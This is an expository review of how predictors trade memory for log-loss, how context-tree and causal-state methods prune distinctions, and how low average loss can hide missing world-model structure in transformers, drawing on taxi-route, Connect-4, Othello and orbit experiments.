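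Keeping a quantity up to date can take far more memory than recording it once. Feng and Meng's example is the number of ones among the last n bits. For n = 1,000, ten bits of memory can hold the count at any one moment. But when a new bit arrives, the predictor must add it to the count and subtract the oldest bit, so it has to know what that bit was. In the stream of noisy copies, tracking the count to a fixed accuracy takes memory proportional to n.

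A transformer can reread its context, so at the end of the block it can look up the opening bit if its window is long enough. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* concludes that nothing in ordinary training forces a transformer to compress the past into a belief state. To guarantee a belief state, the paper requires that each state follow from the previous one and the new token, the same kind of extra condition that Shalizi and Shalizi gave. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also argues that ordinary forward training doesn't find a compact belief state.

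Feng and Meng count any stored record of past tokens as part of a predictor's state. By that definition, a transformer with the whole block in its context window hasn't merged the two contexts, even if its calculations at token 500 are identical for both.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem limits the average error, not the error at any particular moment. If the average excess is 0.1 bits, at most a tenth of all tokens can follow contexts where the expected excess is 1 bit or more, but we can't tell from the theorem which tokens these are or whether anything important depends on them. Sharan and colleagues interpret the result both as an explanation of why simple models predict well and as a criticism of average error as a measure.

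An average excess of 0.1 bits still allows the predicted probability of an event to be off by up to 0.19 on average. This limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability using KL divergence. For a source with 1,024 hidden states, the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 0.01 only when the window is at least about 35,000 tokens long.

Errors that are small per token can add up to a large loss over a long sequence. Feng and Meng compare limits on per-token and total excess loss for sources with two hidden states. The memory a predictor needs doesn't depend on the sequence's length if it is allowed a fixed excess loss per token, but the number of bits of memory grows with the logarithm of the length if the total must stay below a fixed limit. In one example, their method needs 51 memory states to keep the total excess loss below 0.1 nats over 100 tokens,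 and 183 states over 10,000 tokens.

When E is infinite, the bound is infinite too, so it doesn't limit the loss. This happens when the gaps shrink so slowly that their sum diverges. A short window can still do well then. Riechers and colleagues consider drawing one coin from a bag of coins with many different biases and tossing it forever. As the number of coins grows, the gap after L tosses approaches 1/(2L) nats, or about 0.72/L bits. The sum of these gaps grows without limit, but a window of 100 tosses loses only about 0.007 bits per toss.

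E can also be manageable when there are infinitely many hidden states. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) studies processes in which the waiting times between events are random and independent, such as the days between one driver's accidents. The hidden state is the number of days until the next event, which can be any whole number, but a record of 1,000 days contains at most about 10 bits of information about the initial state.

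Natural text may have infinite E. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimate that the information shared by the two halves of a passage grows as a power of its length. If that growth continued indefinitely with an exponent of one half, for example, making the window four times as long would halve the gap. Measuring how strongly pairs of distant tokens depend on each other can't show how fast the shared information grows. The same paper constructs two families of artificial sources with the same dependence between tokens at any given distance, yet the shared information grows as a power of the length in one family and only logarithmically in the other.

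Finally, the theorem is about the best predictor with a given window, and finding that predictor can take an impractical amount of data. The simplest method is to count how often each token follows each possible window and keep the counts in a table. For a window of 100 bits, the table has about 10³⁰ rows. Sharan and colleagues prove that such a table predicts well for a hidden Markov model, but only after a number of tokens that is exponential in the window length. They guarantee only that its probabilities are close to the true ones on average. Its log-loss could still be infinite, because the table gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed a given window in the data.

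A better learning method can't always avoid this. A hidden Markov model with n states and d symbols has only about n² + nd parameters, and about that many samples would be enough to predict well if computing time were unlimited. Sharan and colleagues show that for some of these models, any efficient algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in (log n)/ε, where ε is the target average error. The proof assumes that certain logic puzzles are as hard as researchers believe. The models in the proof emit a run of random symbols and then several noisy bits that follow from those symbols by a secret rule, which an algorithm would have to work out to predict the bits.

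When a source has few hidden states and few symbols, some methods predict better than counting windows. Han and colleagues average over all possible sequences of hidden states. After N tokens their excess is on the order of (log N)/N, while the best earlier guarantee, which came from window models, fell only as 1/log N. Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.00001 compared with 0.07 after a million tokens. But the computing time rises steeply with the number of states and symbols, and for large models Han and colleagues prove limits similar to Sharan and colleagues' on what efficient algorithms can achieve. In practice, then, the choice of window is a compromise. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) reports that, in experiments on short children's stories, longer contexts improved prediction over a wide range but also widened the gap between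 performance on training text and new text.

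## The view that a good predictor drops what matters least

Using the same window length for every context is a crude compromise, because some contexts require a long memory and others hardly any. In English, the letter after a "q" is almost always "u", whatever came before. Several methods for building predictors therefore look further back only where that improves the predictions enough. Their designers deliberately leave out distinctions that barely reduce log-loss, and their reasons are the best argument that this is sound modelling.

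The case for this view is that predictors have limited data and memory. A predictor that separates more contexts has fewer examples from which to learn what follows each one. Marzen and Crutchfield (2018), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, point out that for many sources, perhaps most, storing the exact causal states would take infinite memory. Any real predictor of such a source has to lose some information, and it does best to lose the information that matters least for prediction.

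### Pruning contexts that don't pay

Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Data Compression System*, introduced a method that builds a tree of contexts while it reads a string of bits. The root is the empty context, the next level holds the last bit, the level after that the last two bits, and so on. Each node counts how often a 0 and a 1 followed its context. At each fork, the algorithm compares a context with the two longer contexts that extend it by one older bit. Predicting from the shorter context in both cases raises the average log-loss by the pair's merge cost. After t bits, the algorithm treats the longer contexts as distinct only if this cost is more than (log t)/t.

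The threshold comes from counting the bits needed to describe the model. Writing down a count takes about log t bits, or (log t)/t per token, and a distinction should reduce log-loss by more than that. Rissanen adds that a similar penalty applies even to a predictor that learns as it reads and never writes its counts down, because errors in its estimates add about (log t)/(2t) bits per token for each probability it has to learn. If merging two contexts adds less loss than this, the predictor achieves lower log-loss without the distinction.

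The threshold falls as data accumulate, so a distinction that isn't worth making after 10,000 tokens may be worth making after 100,000. Merging the contexts in the rare reversal described earlier adds 0.00025 bits per token to the log-loss, which exceeds the threshold after about 63,000 tokens. For the common nudge, merging adds 0.00018 bits per token, which exceeds the threshold after about 91,000 tokens. For sources with a limited set of contexts, Rissanen proves that the algorithm eventually includes all the contexts that matter and that its log-loss approaches the entropy rate.

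Each of the two longer contexts must also make up a minimum share of the data, and this minimum shrinks very slowly, as 1/√(log t). A rare context can fail this condition long after the distinction would have reduced log-loss on balance. How long depends on a constant that the user chooses.

This scheme doesn't penalize a distinction for distance alone, because the user can choose the order in which the tree considers past tokens. In Rissanen's example, an image is 100 dots wide, and each dot depends on the one before it and the one above it, which is 100 tokens back. A tree ordered by recency would need 2¹⁰⁰ contexts to reach both, but a tree that starts with the four nearest dots in the picture needs 16.

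### One pruning decision

Bühlmann and Wyner (1999) studied a version of this method for any finite alphabet in *Variable Length Markov Chains*. They start from the problem that the number of free probabilities in a fixed-window model grows quickly with the length of the window, and that no models of intermediate size are available. For the four letters of DNA, a model that treats every possible window separately has 48 free probabilities with a window of two letters, 3,072 with five and about 3.1 million with ten, and no window length gives a model with, for example, 72.

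Their algorithm first grows a tree that is far too large, keeping contexts as long as they have occurred at least twice. It then works back from the longest contexts and cuts a longer context back to the shorter one when

N · D(p_long‖p_short) < C ln n,

where N is the number of times the longer context occurred, n is the length of the data and C is a constant. The left side is the total extra log-loss, in nats, from predicting with the shorter context every time the longer one occurred. The proof that the method finds the right tree requires C to be more than twice the alphabet size plus four, which is 8 for a binary alphabet.

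Take a million binary tokens and set C to 9, so that the threshold is 9 × 13.8 = 124 nats.

- **Rare reversal.** The rare context a occurs 100 times. "Yes" follows it with probability 0.9, but the shorter context gives "yes" only 0.101. The divergence is 1.75 nats, so the total is 175 nats and the algorithm keeps a.
- **Common nudge.** One of the two contexts occurs 50,000 times. "Yes" follows it with probability 0.55, and the shorter context gives 0.525. The divergence is 0.00126 nats, so the total is 63 nats and the algorithm cuts the context. The other context in the pair has almost the same total and goes too.

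In the reversal, the common context b has a total of only 0.35 nats, so the algorithm cuts it and uses the shorter context's prediction there, leaving a as the only exception to the general rule. With half a million tokens, the algorithm would cut a as well, because its total would be 88 nats, below the threshold of 118.

The contexts that remain after pruning can reflect real structure. Bühlmann and Wyner applied the method to the protein-coding parts of a stretch of fruit-fly DNA, after reducing the four letters to two by treating G as C and A as T. Every context in the resulting tree had length 0, 3 or 6. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, and the algorithm found this grouping although nobody had built it in.

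### Ignoring rare contexts altogether

Ron, Singer and Tishby use a similar tree, called a prediction suffix tree, in *The Power of Amnesia*. They add a longer context when its frequency times its divergence from the shorter context reaches a fixed threshold. They explain that divergence alone is not enough because it can be large when the context's probability is "so small that we can neglect those cases".

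A tree that stopped growing at the first token that makes no difference could miss an earlier token that does. In one of their examples, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the last bit is 0, just as when nothing is known. But the probability that the next bit is 0 is 3/4 after 00 and 1/4 after 10. The algorithm therefore keeps testing longer contexts up to a maximum length, skipping only those that are too rare.

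In a fuller journal version, Ron, Singer and Tishby (1996) prove how little the skipped contexts can cost. Suppose the source has n states and its memory never reaches back more than L tokens. Then at most nL contexts can matter. The algorithm ignores any that come before less than a share ε₀ of tokens. It also gives every possible next token at least a small probability γ, so the extra log-loss after an ignored context is never more than log(1/γ). Altogether, the ignored contexts add at most

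nL · ε₀ · log(1/γ)

per token. For a source with 100 states, a maximum memory of ten tokens and an alphabet of 27 characters, a target excess of 0.1 bits lets the algorithm ignore every context rarer than about three in a million. Together these contexts can use up at most half the target. The guarantee depends on n and L being limited, and Ron and colleagues say themselves that natural sequences have no simple underlying source of this kind.

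They also tested the method on English. They trained it on every book of the Bible except Genesis, which they kept for testing, and allowed contexts of up to 30 characters. Some contexts in the finished model had two characters, such as "qu", and others had eight or nine, such as "shall be".

| Model | States | Log-loss on Genesis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 2 characters | 729 | 0.560 |
| Fixed window of 3 characters | 19,683 | 0.555 |
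| Variable window | 432 | 0.456 |

(The values fit logarithms to base 27, the size of the alphabet. If so, the last two are about 2.64 and 2.17 bits per character.)

Lengthening the fixed window from two characters to three multiplied the number of states by 27 and hardly improved the score. The variable-window model did much better with about a forty-fifth as many states as the three-character model, because it used them for the contexts where a longer memory helps. Some of the lost detail may still matter. When Ron and colleagues scrambled all the spaces and about a tenth of the letters in a passage from Genesis, the model restored most of it but changed "waters" to "altars" in "the gathering together of the waters".

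### Lossy causal states

Context trees can only merge contexts that end in the same tokens. Still and Crutchfield drop this restriction and look for the best compromise between memory and prediction among all groupings of histories. They minimize

I(past; state) + β · I(past; future | state).

The first term is the information that the model's state keeps about the past, and the second is the information about the future that the state loses. β sets how many bits of memory are worth using to keep one more bit of information about the future. As β grows, the solution approaches the exact causal states. As β shrinks, the states merge until only one is left.

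In their small artificial source, the best three-state model keeps the two most distinctive of the six predictions and uses its third state for an average of the other four. This fits the view that a good compressed predictor keeps the largest differences between predictions and drops the small ones.

The calculation is hard to do directly because it needs a table of every possible past against every possible future. With binary tokens, Marzen and Crutchfield put the practical limit at pasts and futures of about 16 tokens each. Earlier calculations used much shorter ones. For the even process, in which Bs come in runs of even length, one calculation used pasts of three tokens and futures of two, and captured only 27% of the past-future information.

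Marzen and Crutchfield prove that a much smaller table gives the same answer. It has the causal states on one side and the *reverse-time causal states* on the other. Reverse-time causal states are classes of futures that give the same probabilities for the entire past. One of their examples, the random insertion process, has only three causal states, A, B and C. In state A, the process emits a random bit. If the bit is 1, it moves to C. If the bit is 0, it moves to B, where it inserts a second random bit before moving to C. In C, it emits a 1 and returns to A. The process spends 2/5 of its time in A, 1/5 in B and 2/5 in C.

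From their table, one can work out what each merge saves and loses, in bits.

| Merged states | Memory saved | Information about the future lost |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.551 | 0.275 |
| B and C | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| A and C | 0.800 | 0.800 |

States A and B merge first. The next token is a random bit in both, and they differ only in what comes later. Merging them loses half a bit of information for each bit of memory saved, so it is worthwhile when β is below 2. State C always leads to futures that the other two can't produce. Merging it with either or both loses a full bit for each bit saved, so it is worthwhile only when β is below 1. In Marzen and Crutchfield's calculations, changes occur at exactly these two values.

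The merge that loses the least information can still lose a lot. Merging A and B loses 22% of the 1.246 bits that the past of this process provides about its future. In the even process, as in a fixed cycle, the two causal states share no possible futures, so the best model keeps both states or neither.

Which distinctions matter least also depends on how far ahead one predicts. Marzen and Crutchfield analyze a chaotic system with four causal states, again labelled A to D. As the model is allowed more memory, it distinguishes the states in alphabetical order, so it separates C from D last. Ranking the states by how predictable the next token is would have put C ahead of B.

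### When average error is the real goal

For some uses, average prediction accuracy is what matters. Sharan and colleagues name financial prediction and low-level language tasks such as reading printed characters, where a system needs help choosing between similar-looking letters. They call their short-memory theorem "extremely positive" for these uses. A model with a short window is good enough regardless of the dependencies in the market, and with more data one can lengthen the window to improve predictions further.

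Betting shows why log-loss suits this kind of use. Suppose a gambler repeatedly divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Compared with a gambler who knows the true probabilities, they lose growth at a rate exactly equal to the predictor's excess log-loss. If a distinction barely affects the log-loss, it barely affects the money either. (For markets, Sharan and colleagues assume that the past-future information is small enough for the theorem to be useful, and don't measure it.)

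This gambler, though, bets in the same mix of contexts that the score averages over. The argument for dropping distinctions that barely affect average log-loss depends on that condition, which can easily fail.

### When use differs from training

Let f(c) be the frequency of context c in training and u(c) its frequency in use. Write KL_c for the divergence between the true prediction in c and the predictor's, and suppose that the true predictions stay the same. The excess log-loss is Σ f(c) KL_c in training and Σ u(c) KL_c in use. Each term of the second sum is u(c)/f(c) times the matching term of the first, so

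excess in use ≤ max(u/f) × excess in training.

If no context is more than twice as common in use as in training, the excess log-loss can at most double. This guarantee covers the gambler and many ordinary applications.

But the ratio can be very large for a rare context. Suppose a predictor makes a 3-bit error in a context that comes before one token in a million, and predicts perfectly everywhere else. In training, the error adds 0.000003 bits per token. If that context comes before one token in ten when the predictor is used, the error adds 0.3 bits per token, 100,000 times as much. The bound is exact here because all the excess loss comes from one context.

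The same goes for distant dependencies. In the source where the last token of each 1,000-token block repeats the first, forgetting the first token adds 0.001 bits of loss per token on average. But for someone who uses the predictor only to predict the last token of each block, it adds a full bit every time. To remedy this problem with average error, Sharan and colleagues suggest scoring predictors only at chosen steps.

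The formula also gives very different worst cases for the rare reversal and the common nudge, although the two merges add about the same small loss in training. If the reversed context comes up one time in ten in use, merging it adds 0.25 bits. Merging the nudge's two contexts can never add more than 0.0018 bits, even if every token in use follows one of them, because the divergence is no larger than that in either context. At worst, merging the reversal adds about 1,400 times as much loss as merging the nudge.

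The case for dropping a distinction is much stronger when the two predictions nearly agree than when one of the contexts is rare. If the predictions nearly agree, the error stays small however often each context occurs, whereas an error in a rare context matters little only while that context stays rare, and something as ordinary as a detour on a taxi route can make it common. Pruning by frequency times divergence doesn't distinguish these cases, because the training score depends only on the product. A minimum frequency is worse in this respect, because it removes rare contexts however different their predictions are.

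A designer who knows the frequencies in use can simply replace f with u when deciding what to prune. The problem is harder when nobody has yet specified what the predictor will be used for.

### When later tasks are unknown

In *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, Soltanalian (2026) asks how much information a system must retain if it learns first and receives its task afterwards. He measures success by regret, the extra expected loss compared with a decision based on all the original evidence. The retained information must keep regret below a set limit for every task in a given family. His tasks are decisions with bounded losses, so the results don't carry over directly to log-loss.

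Two families of tasks show what determines whether a good predictor drops what matters least. In both, the world consists of 20 independent fair bits. In the first family, each task is to report one of the bits. In the second, the first bit, B, is a general rule, and the other 19 bits determine which of 524,288 places is the exception. Each task is to report the value at a given place. That value is B everywhere except at the exception, where it is the opposite of B.

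With no error allowed, both families require all 20 bits. If each answer may be wrong one time in ten, the first family requires 10.6 bits, because knowing one bit doesn't help predict any other. The second requires only about 0.53 bits, enough to store a slightly noisy copy of B. A system that stores B but not the location of the exception will be wrong about any given place with a probability of only two in a million.

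This supports the view where it seemed weakest, since the limit applies to the worst task rather than to an average over tasks. But the theory requires that the task be chosen independently of the state of the world, which is another form of the condition on u and f. If people tended to ask about a place because it was the exception, the system that kept only B would be wrong nearly every time.

Soltanalian also derives a rule for worlds with ever finer levels of detail. Each level divides the world into more regions, and a question at that level can cover several of them at once. The penalty for ignoring a level is the weight of an error there times the share of regions that one question can cover. The rule keeps the coarse levels and drops every level from the point where this penalty falls to D. No other method saves more than a constant number of bits compared with this rule, provided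 the penalty at least halves every few levels.

A predictor must keep far more detail when the weight of an error falls more slowly with each level. Suppose each level splits every region in two and a question can combine half of the regions. If the weight falls by a factor of four with each level, a limit of D = 0.001 requires five levels, at one bit each. If the weight at level j is 1/j, the same limit requires about 500 levels, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

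Unrelated tasks are the least favorable case. Soltanalian proves that if the tasks fall into groups that depend on independent facts, the information required for all the groups is the sum of what each group requires alone. If there are infinitely many requests, each for its own independent fair bit, no finite memory can answer them all with any useful accuracy, even though each bit would be easy to record by itself.

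## The view that a low average loss can hide missing structure

The case for dropping distinctions that barely affect average loss rests on the assumption that average error is the right thing to minimize. Sharan and colleagues doubt this for language. Their short-memory theorem shows that a short-window predictor can score well even when dependencies reach far back, so they also read it as "a kind of negative result" about average error as a measure. No single short passage of a story carries its main message, so a score that a short-window model can reach is poor evidence that a model follows the story.

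Their example is *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film whose script came from a recurrent neural network. Most of the sentences make sense individually, but the film has no plot. They think part of the trouble is that average error gives too much credit for guessing common words such as "a" and "the". A test made of questions about the text would be harder for a model with a short window to pass.

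The theorem shows only that a predictor with missing structure can score well. To find out whether trained networks do miss structure, researchers mostly use small artificial worlds, where they know the true structure and can check whether a network has learned it.

### A rule that seldom applies

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study worlds, such as board games and street maps, that work like a deterministic finite automaton. Such a world has a finite number of states, and in each state a token is either illegal or leads to exactly one next state. A model *recovers* the automaton if the sequences it can generate from any point are exactly the legal ones.

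They prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal sequence, it is exactly right about which tokens can come next. This follows because a sequence is legal when each of its tokens is legal in turn, so a model that never errs about the next token never errs about a whole sequence. But a model that is right after nearly every legal sequence may have recovered almost nothing of the automaton.

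Their example is a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row doesn't end the game. The only rule is that nobody can play in a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column. A predictor could ignore the board and always give each column a probability of 1/7. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, 99.3% of all possible boards have no full column, and on those boards all seven moves are legal.

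The predictor's log-loss is also low. Suppose both players choose at random among the open columns. When k columns are open, each has a true probability of 1/k, so the predictor's excess log-loss is log₂(7/k) bits per move. That is zero while all seven columns are open, 0.22 bits when one is full and 2.81 bits when only one is left. A game lasts 7,000 moves, and the first column typically fills after about 6,700. The excess over the whole game is about 230 bits, or 0.033 bits per move, all of it after the first column fills.

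The total excess loss grows only with the square root of the column height. With a million rows, the predictor would be within about 0.001 bits per move of the best possible score, while a perfect predictor would have to keep count of all seven columns throughout the game.

### Compression and distinction

Checking one move at a time does not detect this kind of missing structure. Vafa and colleagues base two better tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves, the shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

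The states here are like causal states, except that they depend only on which continuations are legal, not how probable they are. Neural networks give every token some probability, so the tests count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of at least 1%.

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
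- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states. *Recall* is the share of the shortest truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the states.

Neither test is enough alone. The predictor that ignores the Connect-4 board accepts every continuation after every context, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has a recall of zero.

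### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

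They built three sets of routes and trained a separate model on each. The first two sets connect the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. One uses the shortest path, and the other uses the shortest path after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic. The third set consists of random walks, and each walk's destination is the place where it stops.

By ordinary measures, all three models did well. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were truly the shortest. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, usually identified the taxi's location. The models scored much lower on the new tests.

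| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
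| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

For the detour rows, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The percentages in those rows are the chance of a replacement at each step. The researchers always left a legal route to the destination.

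They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each one, using real streets wherever they could and adding a new street only when the model made an illegal turn. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they changed turns at random in correct routes, matching the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's faults went beyond occasional random mistakes.

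The next-turn test checks only whether the model's top prediction is legal, which is a far looser standard than a small excess log-loss. At a typical intersection with two exits, a model can always predict a legal turn and still give the two exits badly wrong probabilities. The experiment therefore shows directly that high next-turn validity can hide missing structure, but the Connect-4 calculation is clearer evidence that low log-loss can too.

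### What the training routes make costly

The excess log-loss formula may explain why the random-walk model did much better than the other two. Shortest-path data contains no taxis that have gone off course, so predictions for them don't affect the score on that data set. Two intersections also need separate predictions there only if the best routes through them require different turns. Random walks leave intersections by every available exit, so confusing two intersections with different exits repeatedly raises the log-loss.

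The detour results fit this explanation. A shortest-path route in the validation data has about 38 turns, so a 1% detour rate leaves roughly two routes in three without a detour. The share of valid routes fell to almost exactly that level, so nearly every route with a detour ended up with an illegal turn.

The random-walk model also had the most training text, but that can't be the whole reason. The noisy-shortest-path model was the same size and was trained on its data five times over, for a total of about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. It still scored only 0.05 on compression.

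Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, a game in which players place and flip discs on a 64-square board. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while a model trained on random legal games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model finished 5% of its games without an illegal move, and the random-game model finished 97%. Strong players avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games provide little evidence about the rules.

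Researchers can also run the tests on general language models by asking them whether a statement is consistent with earlier ones. In puzzles about three people in three seats, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The eight models in the comparison ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. All of them are long out of date, so the result is little evidence about current models.

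### Small errors over long texts

Missing structure can also stay hidden because people score a predictor one token at a time on real text but then use it to generate long texts. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, so an excess log-loss of 0.001 bits per token becomes 10 bits over 10,000 tokens. The model then gives a real text of that length about a thousandth of its true probability, in the geometric mean.

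The effect on generated text depends on the kind of error. In a bad case, a model is perfect except that, before each token, it has a 0.07% chance of slipping into nonsense and never recovering. On real text, where the nonsense never occurs, giving it 0.07% of the probability adds only 0.001 bits per token to the loss. But when the model generates its own text, it has about an even chance of having slipped by token 1,000, and only about one text in 1,000 reaches 10,000 tokens intact. The training loss also doesn't measure whether the model can recover.

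Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, show how weak the general guarantee from a low average loss is. Pinsker's inequality uses the model's excess loss to limit how much the frequency of any yes-or-no property can differ between its texts and real texts. With an excess of 0.001 bits per token, this limit reaches 100% at about 2,900 tokens, so it places no constraint on longer texts.

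They also measured how a model's uncertainty drifts as it generates text. If a model were accurate, its average uncertainty while generating would match its log-loss on real text. For the language model GPT-2, the log-loss was about 4.6 bits per token, but the uncertainty rose to about 5.9 bits as it generated more text.

Much larger models have the same problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured this gap in text of up to 1,024 tokens generated by models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The fitted trend implies that making a model a hundred times larger would shrink the gap by only about 20% on encyclopedia articles and stories, but by about three quarters on computer code.

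Their explanation is that text has so many rare words and ideas that even a huge training set contains many of them only once. A model must assign these some probability, and when it produces one, it has to continue from a context it has rarely been trained on. Code has fewer such rarities, which is consistent with its faster improvement, although three data sets are a limited test of the idea.

The gap measures drift, and a model could drift without lacking any particular piece of structure. But a model can get better at writing long texts while its log-loss gets worse. Developers usually counter drift by cutting off unlikely tokens during writing or by training the model further to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that both methods reduce the excess uncertainty but raise log-loss on human text.

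### The structure most at risk

The most obvious risk is in states that rarely appear in training, such as a taxi position off the best route or an Othello position that no strong player would allow. A model may handle such states well by generalizing from common ones, but a low average loss is weak evidence that it does.

A model may also miss a rule that seldom applies, even when it constantly sees the objects the rule governs. Every Connect-4 move is played in a column, but the rule against playing in a full column excludes nothing in the first six moves. A model could see millions of these opening moves without any evidence that the rule exists.

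The remaining risk is that a model misses facts whose consequences come late. In chess, a king that has moved and returned to its original square can no longer castle. The board looks the same as it would if the king had never moved, and the difference may not affect any legal move until much later, if at all.

Trained networks seem to miss this kind of difference. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task, then briefly retrained them on small datasets that gave each true state a random label, 0 or 1. If a model generalizes according to the true states, it should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to histories that lead to different states.

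One of the researchers' worlds was a line of up to five positions, along which a token can move left, move right or stay put. On a five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves and differ only in their distance from the ends. The models tended to group states that allow the same next moves, both on the line and in Othello. When the researchers retrained an Othello model to draw the board, it often drew a board that was wrong but had exactly the right legal moves.

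In the same study, a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The formula that best fitted its answers was odd, differed from Newton's law, and changed with each of five samples of solar systems. A simpler predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

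The orbit result is less surprising in terms of log-loss, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. A model trained only to predict paths would therefore gain little from representing the mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the model two force readings from each test system. They also found a similar failure with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where mass affects the paths more.

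*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the transformer's lack of three helpful general preferences: nearby positions should have similar representations, small errors should not build up, and the recent past should matter most. Predictive success alone had not determined which model of the orbits transformers learned. With these preferences built in, they did learn the Newtonian model, and the length of the context controlled which model they learned.

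### How much is really missing?

Critics of the taxi experiment can point to its small models, its narrow data, and tests that are stricter than they look. The compression test takes 30 continuations that the model generates after one route and checks every token of them after the other route. The pair fails if the model gives any of these tokens a probability below 1%. Continuations to distant destinations run to about 80 tokens, so the test checks about 2,400 tokens for each pair. If failures were independent, a failure rate of one token in 3,500 would be enough to lower the score to 0.5.

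The scores also depend on the probability threshold. At a threshold of 1%, a token with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure, although the difference adds almost nothing to log-loss. At 0.01%, the random-walk model scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall, which suggests it has learned most of the structure. The shortest-path models still score poorly at every threshold Vafa and colleagues tried.

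Another objection is that the tests draw evenly from all the states, including ones that are rare or absent in training. Even weighting is reasonable for checking whether the model has the whole map, but it exaggerates the problem for someone who will use the model only on typical trips. However, when Vafa and colleagues redrew the maps using trips like those in training, more than 95% of which were valid, they still found streets that don't exist.

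Longer training helps somewhat. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeats the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. The ordinary model then reaches 0.65 on compression and completes 85% of its routes when random detours replace 75% of its turns. Adding a training objective that makes the network predict its own next internal state raises these figures to 0.71 and 95%. All the models score 100% on the next-turn test, so that test can't detect this improvement.

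The same paper compares models trained on short children's stories. The extra objective left next-token loss about the same, but a probe could predict words up to 20 tokens ahead more accurately from the network's internal state. This is a real difference that the loss doesn't show, although an ordinary transformer may leave some of that information in its context and look it up later.

The most serious reply is that the random-walk model did contain the map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a typical pattern for each one. By matching new activity to these patterns, they could identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

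The model also uses these patterns. The researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's true location with the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model took the correct turn for the new location in more than half of the trials. In another test, they inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the model a turn. For 77% of streets, the pattern that grew most was the one for the intersection the turn leads to.

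The model makes illegal turns because it stores the map as thousands of overlapping patterns in a small part of its activity. When the signal for the true location weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in training-like trips and 5.4% in the test trips, but they account for 57% of the trips that go off the map.

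Strengthening the signal for the true location raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the network had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes, and the failures arose later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

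This is strong evidence that the strange map drawn from the model's routes was not the model's internal map. It also weakens the inference from the control with random errors, because the model's errors are not random. They occur when it loses track of its location, and the moves it then makes fit the streets of a different location. But this fault still barely affects the average loss. If the model's log-loss were one bit higher in each of those rare states, its average would rise by only 0.001 bits per token.

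Intersections with the same exits have similar internal patterns, yet the network can still distinguish them. The similarity also makes errors less harmful, because when the network mistakes one intersection for another with a similar pattern, a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other. A tendency to generalize from legal moves, as in the Othello retraining, therefore doesn't prove that the finer distinctions are absent.

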